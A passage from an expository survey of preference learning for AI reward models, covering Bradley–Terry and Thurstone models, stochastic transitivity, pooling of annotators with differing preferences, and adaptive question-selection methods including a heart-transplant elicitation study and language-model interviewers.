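Adding 5 to every utility leaves the differences between them unchanged, so it doesn't affect the answers to comparisons. Comparisons can therefore show that A is the best of three letters, but not that any of them is worth sending. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) sets the zero point by convention, requiring the utilities to sum to zero. A researcher who needs a meaningful zero has to include an option with a known meaning, such as sending no letter.

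In preference data for AI, annotators compare replies to the same prompt. Their choices therefore don't show whether the rewards for all replies to that prompt are too high or too low by the same amount, and this amount can differ between prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example of choosing whether to keep or replace an engine. The reward reconstructed by the formula behind direct preference optimisation is 0.76 too low for every action at low mileage and 0.10 too high for every action at high mileage, but neither shift changes any predicted preference. Similarly, if a reward model gives 3 to a reply to one prompt and 2 to a reply to another, the scores don't show that the first reply is better unless something other than the comparisons puts the scores for the two prompts on a common scale.

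The unit is missing too. With σ for the noise scale and F for the error curve, the model is

P(A over B) = F((*a* − *b*)/σ).

Doubling *a*, *b* and σ leaves the probability unchanged. Shah and colleagues assume that σ is known, and setting it to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry fit above, has the same effect. For one person, fixing σ only sets the unit of measurement. Between people, it hides differences in how much they care. An annotator who picks A 80% of the time may care a lot and answer carelessly, or care little and answer carefully. Comparisons alone can't separate the two, which makes it hard to weigh a habit that nine users mildly like against one that a tenth user badly needs.

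### Red buses and blue buses

Luce's axiom of constant ratios, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, fails for near-identical buses as it does for near-identical letters. In the standard example, half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise the same. Luce's model predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, but more plausibly, half still drive and a quarter take each bus.

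Pairwise data would not reveal this mistake, because commuters offered any two of the three options split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model fits those frequencies perfectly. The mistake appears only when commuters choose among all three. It arises because the errors in the two buses' utilities are correlated, since someone in the mood for a bus likes both. Thurstone's full formula includes a term for this correlation, which his Case V sets to zero.

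The Bradley–Terry model also mispredicts pairwise choices if the red bus is a penny cheaper than the blue one. Suppose 99% of people offered the two buses take the red one. A penny hardly matters to someone deciding whether to drive, so the blue bus beats the car 50% of the time and the red bus beats it 51%. The model gives the blue bus the same value as the car and the red bus a much higher value, so it predicts that the red bus beats the car 99% of the time. The same problem would arise with two versions of a letter that differ by one spelling mistake. Almost everyone prefers the correct version, so the model overestimates how much better it is.

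### Three grades of transitivity

Stochastic transitivity extends the rule "if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C" to choices that vary. It comes in three strengths. Each applies when A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, and each sets a minimum for how often A must beat C. The table uses frequencies of 80% for A over B and 70% for B over C:

| Assumption | What it requires of A over C | In this example |
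|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least half | At least 50% |
| Moderate | At least the smaller of the two frequencies | At least 70% |
| Strong | At least the larger of the two | At least 80% |
| Thurstone's Case V | The distances add up | 91.4% |
| Bradley–Terry | The log-odds add up | 90.3% |

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that strong transitivity follows from placing options on a single scale, because when B lies between A and C, the distance from A to C is at least as large as the distance from A to B or from B to C. The penny-cheaper bus violates strong transitivity, which would require it to be chosen over the car 99% of the time, but it satisfies moderate transitivity.

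The economists He and Natenzon found a model that covers such cases. It divides the difference in utility by a measure of how dissimilar the options are:

P(A over B) = F((*a* − *b*)/distance between A and B).

The two buses are so similar that a penny decides between them, but a car differs enough from either bus that a penny barely affects the choice. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reports that choice probabilities have this form if and only if they are moderately transitive. Because the model is more flexible, choosing one option 99% of the time no longer implies a large difference in utility, so the researcher must also know how similar the options are.

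Weak transitivity fails when choices go in a circle. An annotator might prefer the shorter of two replies unless the longer one is clearly more accurate. Suppose she overlooks one-point differences in accuracy. Reply A is the shortest and scores 6 out of 10 for accuracy, B is longer and scores 7, and C is the longest and scores 8. She picks A over B and B over C because they are shorter, but C over A because she notices the two-point difference in accuracy. No single utility scale fits all three choices. Experiments that repeat questions, described later, have tested for such circles in people's answers.

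*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) examines which of these conditions let a researcher estimate all the choice probabilities from little data on each pair. Under strong transitivity, the average squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items. Under moderate or weak transitivity, it need not fall at all. For example, suppose the replies are divided into a better half and a worse half, and people are indifferent within each half. Moderate transitivity then allows each pair that crosses the divide to have its own frequency, anywhere between 50% and 100%, with which people choose the better reply. The researcher can still measure one of these frequencies by asking about that pair many times, but she can't infer it from answers about the other pairs.

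### Fitting a model that is wrong

When preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, the usual software still returns scores. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what those scores are. They start from a developer's records of chosen and rejected replies. For any two replies A and B to a prompt, the relevant ratio is the probability of a record in which A beat B divided by the probability of one in which B beat A. The data fit the model exactly if and only if each reply can be assigned a positive number *h* such that every such ratio equals *h*(A)/*h*(B).

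Data meet this condition whenever the chosen and rejected replies are drawn independently of each other, given the prompt. For example, a developer might collect single-letter replies, taking the "chosen" ones from a strong AI model that writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the "rejected" ones from a weak model that writes them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time. Each letter's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its two frequencies, which gives 1.79 for A, 0 for B and −1.79 for C. These scores fit the data perfectly, although nobody has compared any letters. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the scores are anyone's utilities.

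Pukdee and colleagues warn that the model may be wrong when someone makes the chosen reply by editing the rejected one. The Code-Preference-Pairs dataset, which adds bugs to working programs, also makes the two replies in a pair dependent. This dependence is a reason to check the model's fit, but it does not prove that the fit is bad, because some dependent data also satisfy the condition on ratios.

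If the condition fails, fitting finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it was compared. KL divergence is the extra loss per comparison from predicting with the model's probability instead of the true one. If people choose A two-thirds of the time and the model predicts half, the divergence is 0.057.

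The weights can decide the ranking. Take a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. Equal numbers of comparisons give three equal scores. If one pair gets eight of every ten comparisons and the others get one each, the fit returns a definite order:

| Pair with eight of every ten comparisons | Fitted order, best first |
|---|---|
| A and B | A, C, B |
| B and C | B, A, C |
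| C and A | C, B, A |

The people and their preferences are the same in all three rows, and even unlimited data would leave the three orders as they are.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their result by simulation. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no Bradley–Terry model could match them, but kept the closest such model the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores approached the expected target for both the original and the altered probabilities. The predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the original case and 6.6 in the altered case. The second error had fallen from 10.2 points with more data, but part of it comes from the model's form, and more data cannot remove that part.

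### Which pairs to compare

Even if the model is correct, the comparisons must link the options. Shah and colleagues derived bounds on the worst-case error of the best possible estimator when *n* comparisons are spread evenly over a fixed set of pairs of *d* options. They assumed a known limit on the size of the utilities, because without one the worst-case error is infinite.

| Which pairs people compare | How the total squared error grows |
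|---|---|
| Every possible pair | *d*²/*n* |
| One reference item with each of the others (a star) | *d*²/*n* |
| A sparse but well-connected set (an expander) | *d*²/*n* |
| Each item with the next, in a chain or ring | between *d*³/*n* and *d*⁴/*n* |
| All pairs within two groups, and one pair between them (a barbell) | between *d*³/*n* and *d*⁴/*n* |

In a chain of twenty replies, the estimated distance from the first to the last is the sum of nineteen estimated steps, so the errors in those steps accumulate. In a barbell, a single compared pair links two groups of replies, and the estimated offset between the groups depends entirely on that pair. Shah and colleagues summarise such weaknesses with the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how often each pair is compared. This eigenvalue is small when only a few comparisons connect large parts of the graph.

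The table leaves out constant factors, which can matter in practice. In a related setting, where people report the size of each difference with normally distributed errors, the full set of eigenvalues determines the error. For twenty replies, a star has about twice the total squared error of comparing every pair, and a chain has seven times the error of comparing every pair. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the error from simple choices depends on the graph in the same way. An expander works best when few questions can be asked, because it compares each reply with only a few others, whereas comparing every pair of twenty replies takes 190 questions before any repeats.

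A researcher may not notice that her comparison graph is poor, because the error in predicting answers for the kinds of pairs already compared grows only as *d*/*n*, whatever the graph. Scores from a barbell graph can therefore predict held-out comparisons well but get the offset between the two groups badly wrong, since almost none of those comparisons compare items from different groups.

Asking people to pick the best of a handful of options, or to give a numerical score instead of a choice, changes only the constant factor and not the growth rates. Whether scores or choices are better therefore depends on which has less noise per answer.

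Pukdee and colleagues extend the idea of connectivity to reward models, which share parameters across replies. Their measure captures whether two scoring functions that differ on the replies of interest must also differ on the training pairs. If they can match on the training pairs, both fit the data equally well. The accuracy bound depends on connectivity and on the margin, which is the true difference between two replies' scores. When the margin is large, the ranking stays correct despite a moderate error in the estimated scores. In their simulations, training pairs in which the rejected replies were extremely bad or extremely good had low connectivity, and models trained on them ranked replies poorly, but high connectivity did not guarantee good rankings.

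They also trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all four models on replies from the last one:

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

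SHP did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF, with about a quarter of its connectivity. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

### Pooling people who want different things

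Everything so far could describe one person. Developers usually train a single reward model on answers from many. Let 60% of annotators prefer A by 2 and the other 40% prefer B by 4, in units of their own noise. The first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second 1.8% of the time, so the share of answers for A is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.536.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 2 units of utility, 40% prefer B by 4, and their choices follow a logistic curve. About 54% of answers then favour A, and a Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by 0.14. Average utility favours B, because 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4. The two results differ because the logistic curve flattens at its ends. Someone who prefers B by 2 already chooses it 88% of the time, so doubling the strength of that preference adds only ten percentage points.

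More noise would help here, because careful annotators reveal which reply they prefer but little about how strongly. If everyone's errors were twice as large, the two groups would pick A 73% and 12% of the time, only 48.6% of answers would favour A, and the fitted model would rank B above A.

But B may not be the better choice, because the strengths of 2 and 4 are in units of each group's noise. If B's supporters answer with half as much noise as the others, both groups care equally on a common scale, and the average favours A. Anonymous comparisons can't even show that there are two groups, because a population in which everyone prefers A by 0.14 would give the same 54%.

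*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a general account of what pooling does. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is or which instructions she followed. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

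A theorem shows that, with unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, the fitted scores rank options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. The number of wins predicted by the scores must match the observed number for each option, so an option that wins more often overall must get a higher score.

The Borda count can give its highest score to one option even when a majority prefers a different option to every other. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, all without error. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%, the highest of the three. Critics count this as a failure of majority rule, which is debatable because 40% of annotators rank A last and none rank B last.

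The result also depends on how often C, which nobody ranks first, is sampled. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimisation ranks replies by their Borda count over the alternatives the developer sampled. In this example, B beats A if more than a fifth of the sampled replies are C, and A wins if fewer are. An AI model that often writes bad letters like C would therefore change which good letter wins.

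Annotators could exploit this. If A's supporters falsely report that they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive to misreport from known results about voting.

Reward models can do worse than the Borda count when they have too few features to set each option's score independently. Rawat describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues (2024) for scores that are weighted sums of features. Their example has six options and two features, and every voter ranks one particular option above another that is almost identical to it. The Bradley–Terry model reverses this order, because the weights that best fit the large differences between options get this small one wrong.

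Asking people to rank three replies at once can reveal some differences that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while in a second population all six orders are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, but the full rankings distinguish them because the first population produces only two of the six orders. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that such ternary preferences are necessary when annotators differ in ways the data don't record. Later experiments train reward models that represent several groups.

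### Finer representations and circular majorities

Pooling can also produce a circle when no individual has one. If a third of annotators rank the letters A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how such circles interact with the features that a reward model extracts from a reply before scoring it.

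In the example, a coarse set of features can't distinguish A from C, so the model must give them the same score and predict an even split, though people choose C two-thirds of the time. A finer set distinguishes all three letters, but the model still can't fit the circular preferences. The three score differences around the circle must sum to zero, while the log-odds of the choice frequencies sum to 3 log 2, or about 2.08.

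Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's loss above the lowest possible value splits into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different replies as the same because the model's features don't distinguish them. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce. As the features become finer, the embedding loss shrinks, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They measured both parts on simulated data and on three real datasets of joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

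The theorem shows that a circle leaves some loss that no improvement in the features can remove, not that finer features are harmful in themselves. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, extra features can't raise the lowest attainable loss, because the score doesn't have to depend on them. In the example with three letters, the best scores under either set of features are all equal, and the loss above the minimum is 0.057 per comparison in both cases. That loss counts as embedding loss under one set and agreement cost under the other. The higher totals at fine detail in the experiments therefore probably come from imperfect fitting or limited data.

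### Replies from defenders of pooled scores

Pooling is harmless if everyone has the same utilities and their answers differ only through independent random errors of the same kind. Of any two options, the one with the higher utility then has a better chance of beating each rival, so the Borda count preserves the true order. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about the hidden-context work, the speaker says that pooling recovers the underlying order in some scenarios and reverses it in others. How often each happens depends on how much annotators disagree, which we can't determine from the theory.

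Dong and colleagues summarise theorems that others have proved in defence of pooled scores. Xiao and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF follows pairwise majorities, and picks an option that beats every other when one exists, provided a single evaluator labels each pair. Many preference datasets meet that condition. But the "majority" on a pair with one label is one person, so the theorem seems to guarantee agreement with the collected labels rather than with the population they came from.

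Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) showed that suitable weights on the comparisons in the Bradley–Terry loss make the result respect both majorities and unanimous preferences. This answers the objection based on Ge and colleagues' theorem, because the weighting keeps a single score and changes only how much each comparison counts. The weighting doesn't recover how strongly people hold their preferences, and a developer who wants to protect a minority with a lot at stake may not want majorities to prevail.

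*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relays Dai and Fleisig's doubts about the comparison with elections. They argue that voting theory assumes a fixed list of candidates, whereas an AI model can write an enormous range of related replies, and the data change as the model does. A reply that suits both groups may exist even if neither A nor B suits both. The review still concludes that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for combining them, so a developer who pools answers without choosing a rule is still using one.

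## Choosing the next question, tested on simulated respondents

The error bounds for chains, stars and other comparison graphs apply when the researcher fixes every pair before anyone answers. She can instead look at each answer before choosing the next pair. This is called adaptive, or active, elicitation. If the woman with the tenant's letters has picked the blunt reply A over the apologetic reply B three times, asking her a fourth time will teach the researcher little, and a different pair would probably teach more.

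Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated respondents, which are programs that have known utilities and answer in place of people. Simulated respondents cost nothing to question, and researchers can compare their estimates with the true utilities, which they can't do with a person.

### Information gain

Bayesian elicitation is a loop:

1. The researcher starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have.
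2. She scores each candidate question by how much she expects its answer to reduce her uncertainty.
3. She asks the question with the highest score.
4. She updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. Each utility function's probability is multiplied by the chance it gave to the observed answer, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

She repeats steps 2 to 4 until she runs out of questions or the best one is no longer worth the person's time.

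The usual score in step 2 is the information gain. Let *p* be the chance that the person picks the first option if a particular utility function is the true one. The entropy of that choice, in bits, is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain answer. The information gain is then

H(average of *p*) − average of H(*p*),

where both averages run over the current distribution. The first term measures how uncertain the researcher is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain she would still be if she knew the person's utilities, which is the part that comes from noise.

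Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that the woman values firmness and that she values politeness, and considers three questions:

| Question | Picks the first if she values firmness | Picks the first if she values politeness | Entropy of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A or reply B | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Reply A or an exact copy of it | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
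| Reply A or a misspelt copy of it | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0 |

The researcher expects an even split on each of the first two questions, so looking for the least predictable answer gives no reason to prefer either one. But if the woman picks A over B, the probability that she values firmness rises from 50% to 90%, while a choice between identical letters leaves it at 50%.

A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit of information. Identifying one of 1,024 equally likely utility functions therefore takes at least ten answers, and if 10% of answers are wrong, it takes about 19 even with ideal questions.

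Complicated utility functions make it impossible to compute the averages exactly. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead average over 100 plausible functions drawn from the current distribution. Like most such methods, theirs looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that would be informative together but not separately.

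### Volume removal

An earlier score measures how much probability an answer would remove from the possible utility functions. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh et al., 2017) used it to learn how people want a simulated car to drive. Each function loses a fraction 1 − *p* of its probability, where *p* is the probability of that answer if the function is correct. For each question, the method calculates the expected amount that each answer would remove, then chooses the question for which the smaller amount is largest.

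Biyik and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Asking Easy Questions* that two identical options get the highest possible value of this score, even though the answer provides no information. No question can score above ½, because the average chances of the two answers add up to one, so at least one answer has an average chance of 50% or more and removes at most half the probability. Identical options reach ½ because every utility function gives each answer a 50% chance. Either answer halves the probability of every function, and rescaling restores the original distribution. In the table, the choice between A and its copy ties for first place with the choice between A and B.

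An imperfect search for questions may never reach two identical options, but the score still steers it towards pairs that people can't tell apart. Biyik and colleagues proposed using information gain instead, because its second term penalises questions that a person would find hard to answer. In their simulations and a user study, information gain produced easier questions and faster learning.

### Gaussian-process preference models

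To choose questions well, a researcher also needs to know what an answer about one option implies for others. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) provided a way to infer this without assuming a formula for utility. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the utilities of any set of options as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel sets their correlations based on how similar the options are.

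For example, suppose every letter has a prior mean utility of 0 and a variance of 1. A and B are uncorrelated, and a new letter, D, has a correlation of 0.8 with A and none with B. The likelihood is Thurstone's normal-error model, scaled so that the chance of picking A over B is the area under the bell curve to the left of *a* − *b*. After the woman picks A over B once, the mean for A rises to 0.46, the mean for B falls to −0.46, and the mean for D rises to 0.37, although she has never seen D. The chance that she would pick D over B rises from 50% to 70%. A letter uncorrelated with both A and B would keep its mean of 0 and its variance of 1, so the model also shows which letters the researcher still knows little about.

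After even one answer, the distribution over utilities is no longer exactly normal. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) explains that Chu and Ghahramani used Laplace's approximation, which finds the most probable utilities and fits a normal distribution to the curvature at that point. Benavoli and others later identified the exact distribution, a skewed version of the Gaussian process, and showed how to sample from it efficiently.

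The main practical limitation is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of data points, so doubling the data multiplies the time by eight. Approximations that summarise the data with a smaller set of points can reduce this to linear growth.

Chu and Ghahramani's model still gives each option a single utility, so it can't represent circular preferences. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* removes this restriction. As Benavoli explains, its model places the Gaussian process on a function that takes two options and gives the strength of preference between them. This function need not be the difference between two utilities.

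### Minimax regret

A question can score high on information gain by revealing details of a person's utilities that would not change the decision. With minimax regret, the researcher focuses on the decision. She keeps a set of utility functions that fit the answers so far, without assigning them probabilities. An option's regret is the utility lost by not choosing the best one, and she recommends the option whose largest possible regret across this set is smallest.

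Suppose the woman's utility for a letter is *w* times its firmness plus 1 − *w* times its politeness, and the researcher knows only that *w* lies between 0 and 1:

| Reply | Firmness | Politeness | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 3 |

She would recommend C, which loses at most 3 points. That loss occurs at *w* = 0, where B is best. A common strategy is to ask the person to compare the recommended option with the one that causes its largest regret. Boutilier and colleagues (2006) studied this strategy in *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion*.

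If the woman prefers B to C, *w* is below 0.43. B is then best at every remaining value, and the researcher can stop asking. If she prefers C, *w* is at least 0.43, and the recommendation switches to A, which now loses at most 1.43. One more comparison, between A and C, settles the choice. The researcher finds the best letter in at most two questions, while knowing *w* only roughly.

This efficiency depends on a fixed list of options. If someone later writes a new letter, a rough range for *w* may not be enough to tell whether the woman would like it better.

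### Cutting planes

Cutting-plane methods try to learn the weights themselves, so the researcher can apply them to new options. With two attributes, this is a binary search. The researcher invents two letters that are equally good at *w* = 0.5, such as one with firmness 8 and politeness 4 and another with the scores reversed. The respondent's answer shows which half of the range contains *w*. Five error-free answers narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width.

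With more attributes, the possible weights fill a many-sided region, and each answer cuts it with a flat surface. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) places each cut through the analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to the region's boundaries is largest, to avoid removing only a thin slice from one side. The diameter of the remaining region bounds the error, but nobody can say in advance how many questions the method will need, and it sometimes stalls when the researcher wants high accuracy.

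They therefore switch to a second method, sieving, after a fixed number of questions. It starts with a large, finite set of candidate outcomes, each a vector of attribute scores scaled to the same length. A person's favourite such vector points in the same direction as her weights, so finding it also finds her weights. The algorithm has her sort a random sample of candidates through comparisons, then discards every candidate that the resulting order rules out as her favourite. The cuts from the first phase eliminate more candidates without any further questions.

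Both phases assume that utility is a weighted sum of the attributes. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that some such restriction is necessary. If we assume only that improving an attribute never makes an outcome worse for either of two people, finding the outcome with the highest total utility for them can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

The combined method was tested on simulated respondents, using six attributes and 20 randomly drawn sets of weights. Asking random questions did not reach the required accuracy within 250 questions. Sieving alone needed more than 100 when the accuracy target was strict, and cutting planes alone needed up to about 50. The combined method needed fewer questions than sieving alone, cutting planes alone or minimax regret.

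A wrong answer can do lasting damage in such a search, because no later answer can correct it. If *w* is 0.9 and the woman clicks the wrong letter on the first question, the search will end up near 0.5. The same mistake hardly matters if *w* is 0.52, because 0.5 is close to the true value. Lapses of attention on easy questions therefore do much more harm than errors between nearly equal options.

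Zilberstein and colleagues' noisy simulation contained only the first kind. The simulated respondent's error was a random number between −δ and δ, so the respondent never gave a wrong answer when the difference in utility was larger than δ. The method's analysis assumes the same limit. Even so, at δ = 0.1 the error in the estimated weights rose to nearly 0.35, which means they pointed about 20 degrees away from the true ones. The target was 0.05.

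### What chosen questions can recover

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) shows that a learner can sometimes learn the weights only by choosing its questions.

Suppose a researcher receives comparisons collected by someone else, and in each pair one letter is both firmer and more polite than the other. Without noise, the woman always picks that letter, whatever *w* is. A million such answers would be enough to predict her next choice in a pair of the same kind perfectly, but would not reveal how she trades firmness against politeness. A researcher who can invent pairs can instead run the binary search. In Ge and colleagues' version, the number of questions needed for *m* attributes and an error of at most ε grows as *m* log(√*m*/ε).

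To handle noisy answers, the algorithm repeats each question many times and follows the majority. If there is no clear majority, the person must be close to indifferent, so the cut already lies near her true weights and the search along that attribute can stop.

The advantage disappears if passive data are varied enough and the researcher knows the noise model. Under Bradley–Terry noise, even one-sided pairs provide information, because the woman picks a slightly better letter less reliably than a much better one. Ge and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood then recovers the weights, as long as the differences between paired options cover every direction.

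They also argue that chosen questions need fewer answers than passive ones under this noise, but the formula in their theorem doesn't support that. The number of repetitions it requires grows as *m*/ε², no slower than the passive bound. For six attributes, an error of 0.05 and standard logistic noise, their proof requires more than 100,000 repetitions of each question. That number covers the worst case, and far fewer would often be enough. But nobody could run the procedure as written on people, who would also remember their previous answers.

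In Zilberstein and colleagues' simulations, Ge and colleagues' noise-free search needed about as few questions as the combined method. When answers were noisy, the search had the largest error, and the combined method's error was 30% lower.

### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues then used their method on people. American transplant authorities have asked the public which patient attributes, such as blood type or distance from the donor, should count most. Participants in the new study instead compared the results of whole allocation systems on six measures, including years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. In one question, one system had 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than the other but 95 fewer transplants. Participants could also answer that the two were too close to call.

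The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Each then answered ten random questions as a test, and their estimated weights predicted 75.8% of these answers. Excluding the "too close to call" answers raised the figure to 80.0%. If predictions that miss by no more than 0.1 units of utility also count as correct, the figure is 91.2%, but this measure rewards weights that make most options look nearly equal.

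The study shows that people can complete such a questionnaire, but not how many questions adaptive selection saved, because every participant used the same adaptive method. The participants came from academic communities. The analysis excluded those who quit, on average after 8.3 questions, and people who found the comparisons confusing may be over-represented among them.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. In a simulation based on transplant records from 2019, the policy achieved 95% of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. But a rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life achieved 92%. Most of the improvement therefore came from pursuing the measure participants weighted most heavily, and the other five weights added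 about three percentage points.

### Neural reward models

Choosing questions efficiently is harder for a neural network reward model than for a set of six weights, because even a small network has thousands of parameters. Zhou and Biyik therefore track uncertainty in only 200 directions. They train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs, record how its parameters move, and use the main directions of that movement. After each answer, a Kalman filter, an algorithm that engineers use to track moving objects from noisy readings, updates a normal distribution over the parameters' positions along those directions.

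Their main experiments used 12 robot-control and navigation tasks. The simulated respondent compared short clips of behaviour and answered according to the Bradley–Terry model, with noise that made roughly 5% to 15% of its answers wrong. Each method could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000 pairs. Zhou and Biyik measured how well the reward model predicted held-out answers over the course of learning, and compared information gain with random selection for five ways of representing uncertainty:

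| How the method represents uncertainty | Advantage of chosen over random questions | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter in 200 directions | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace's approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's parameters | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

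Choosing questions clearly helped three of the five methods, but had no reliable effect on the new one, the Kalman filter. With chosen questions, the filter scored 0.05 higher than the five networks did with chosen questions, so with random questions it would still have been about 0.04 ahead of them. In this test, a better representation of uncertainty mattered more than better questions. The filter took 12 minutes, while sampling the last layer took 13 hours.

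The choice of score also mattered. When Zhou and Biyik selected questions by the entropy of the predicted answer, or by how much the sampled models disagreed about the winner, chosen questions no longer beat random ones for the two best methods. Entropy has the same problem here as in the table of letters, which is that an answer can be hard to predict simply because it is mostly noise.

Zhou and Biyik also replaced the simulated answers with labels that crowd workers had given for the same tasks. All five methods predicted these answers poorly, and none did better with chosen questions than with random ones. They suspect that the workers wanted different things, which a distribution with a single peak can't represent. But individual workers may also have made errors that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

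Zhou and Biyik also trained simulated robots on the reward models from all five methods. The robots performed about equally well, although the models clearly differed in how accurately they predicted preferences.

### Questions written by language models

All the methods above need someone to describe the options by attributes or supply a pool of pairs, but a language model can write questions from scratch. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a model interviews a person about what she wants. The model can ask open-ended or yes-or-no questions, or invent borderline cases for her to judge. A language model then reads the transcript and predicts her decisions on new cases.

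Li and colleagues tested these interviews on people in three areas: recommending articles, moral judgments and rules for valid email addresses. The interviews often led to better predictions than instructions the participants wrote themselves or examples they labelled. Participants also said the questions brought up things they had not considered. That helps someone writing instructions for an assistant, but it complicates measurement, because some of the recorded preferences may have been created by the interview.

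GATE lets the language model choose what to ask, without calculating how much an answer would reveal. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa et al., 2024) adds that calculation in a system called OPEN. A language model proposes features that might matter to the person, such as an article's topic or length. A separate program keeps a probability distribution over the weights of these features and selects the most informative comparison, which the language model then puts into ordinary words. In the paper's user studies, OPEN outperformed questioning that used only a language model or only statistical methods. OPEN can only learn about features on its list, so if the list contains only topic and length, its questions won't reveal that a reader cares about tone.

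*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to ask better questions. The model questions a second language model that plays a person with a hidden profile, and training reinforces the questions that make a good final response more likely. After two rounds of training, judges preferred its responses to the original model's on 72% of tasks. But a language model playing a person may state its wishes more clearly and consistently than a real person would.

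Verbal answers also don't necessarily predict choices better than a simple formula. In the heart-transplant study, 13 participants explained some of their answers in words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and the participants' choices, then asked them to predict each participant's ten test answers. The linear weights got 82.3% right. The best language model got 73.1% without the weights and 79.2% with them. The gap between 82.3% and 79.2% is only four answers out of 130, too small to suggest the language model was worse, but the explanations showed no benefit.

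### Respondents that break the rules

A simulated respondent usually follows the noise model that the method assumes. Zhou and Biyik generated labels from a Bradley–Terry model and also used a Bradley–Terry likelihood. Zilberstein and colleagues simulated a respondent with exactly linear utilities. Such tests show that a method works, and how many questions it needs, when its assumptions hold, but they can't show whether people meet those assumptions.

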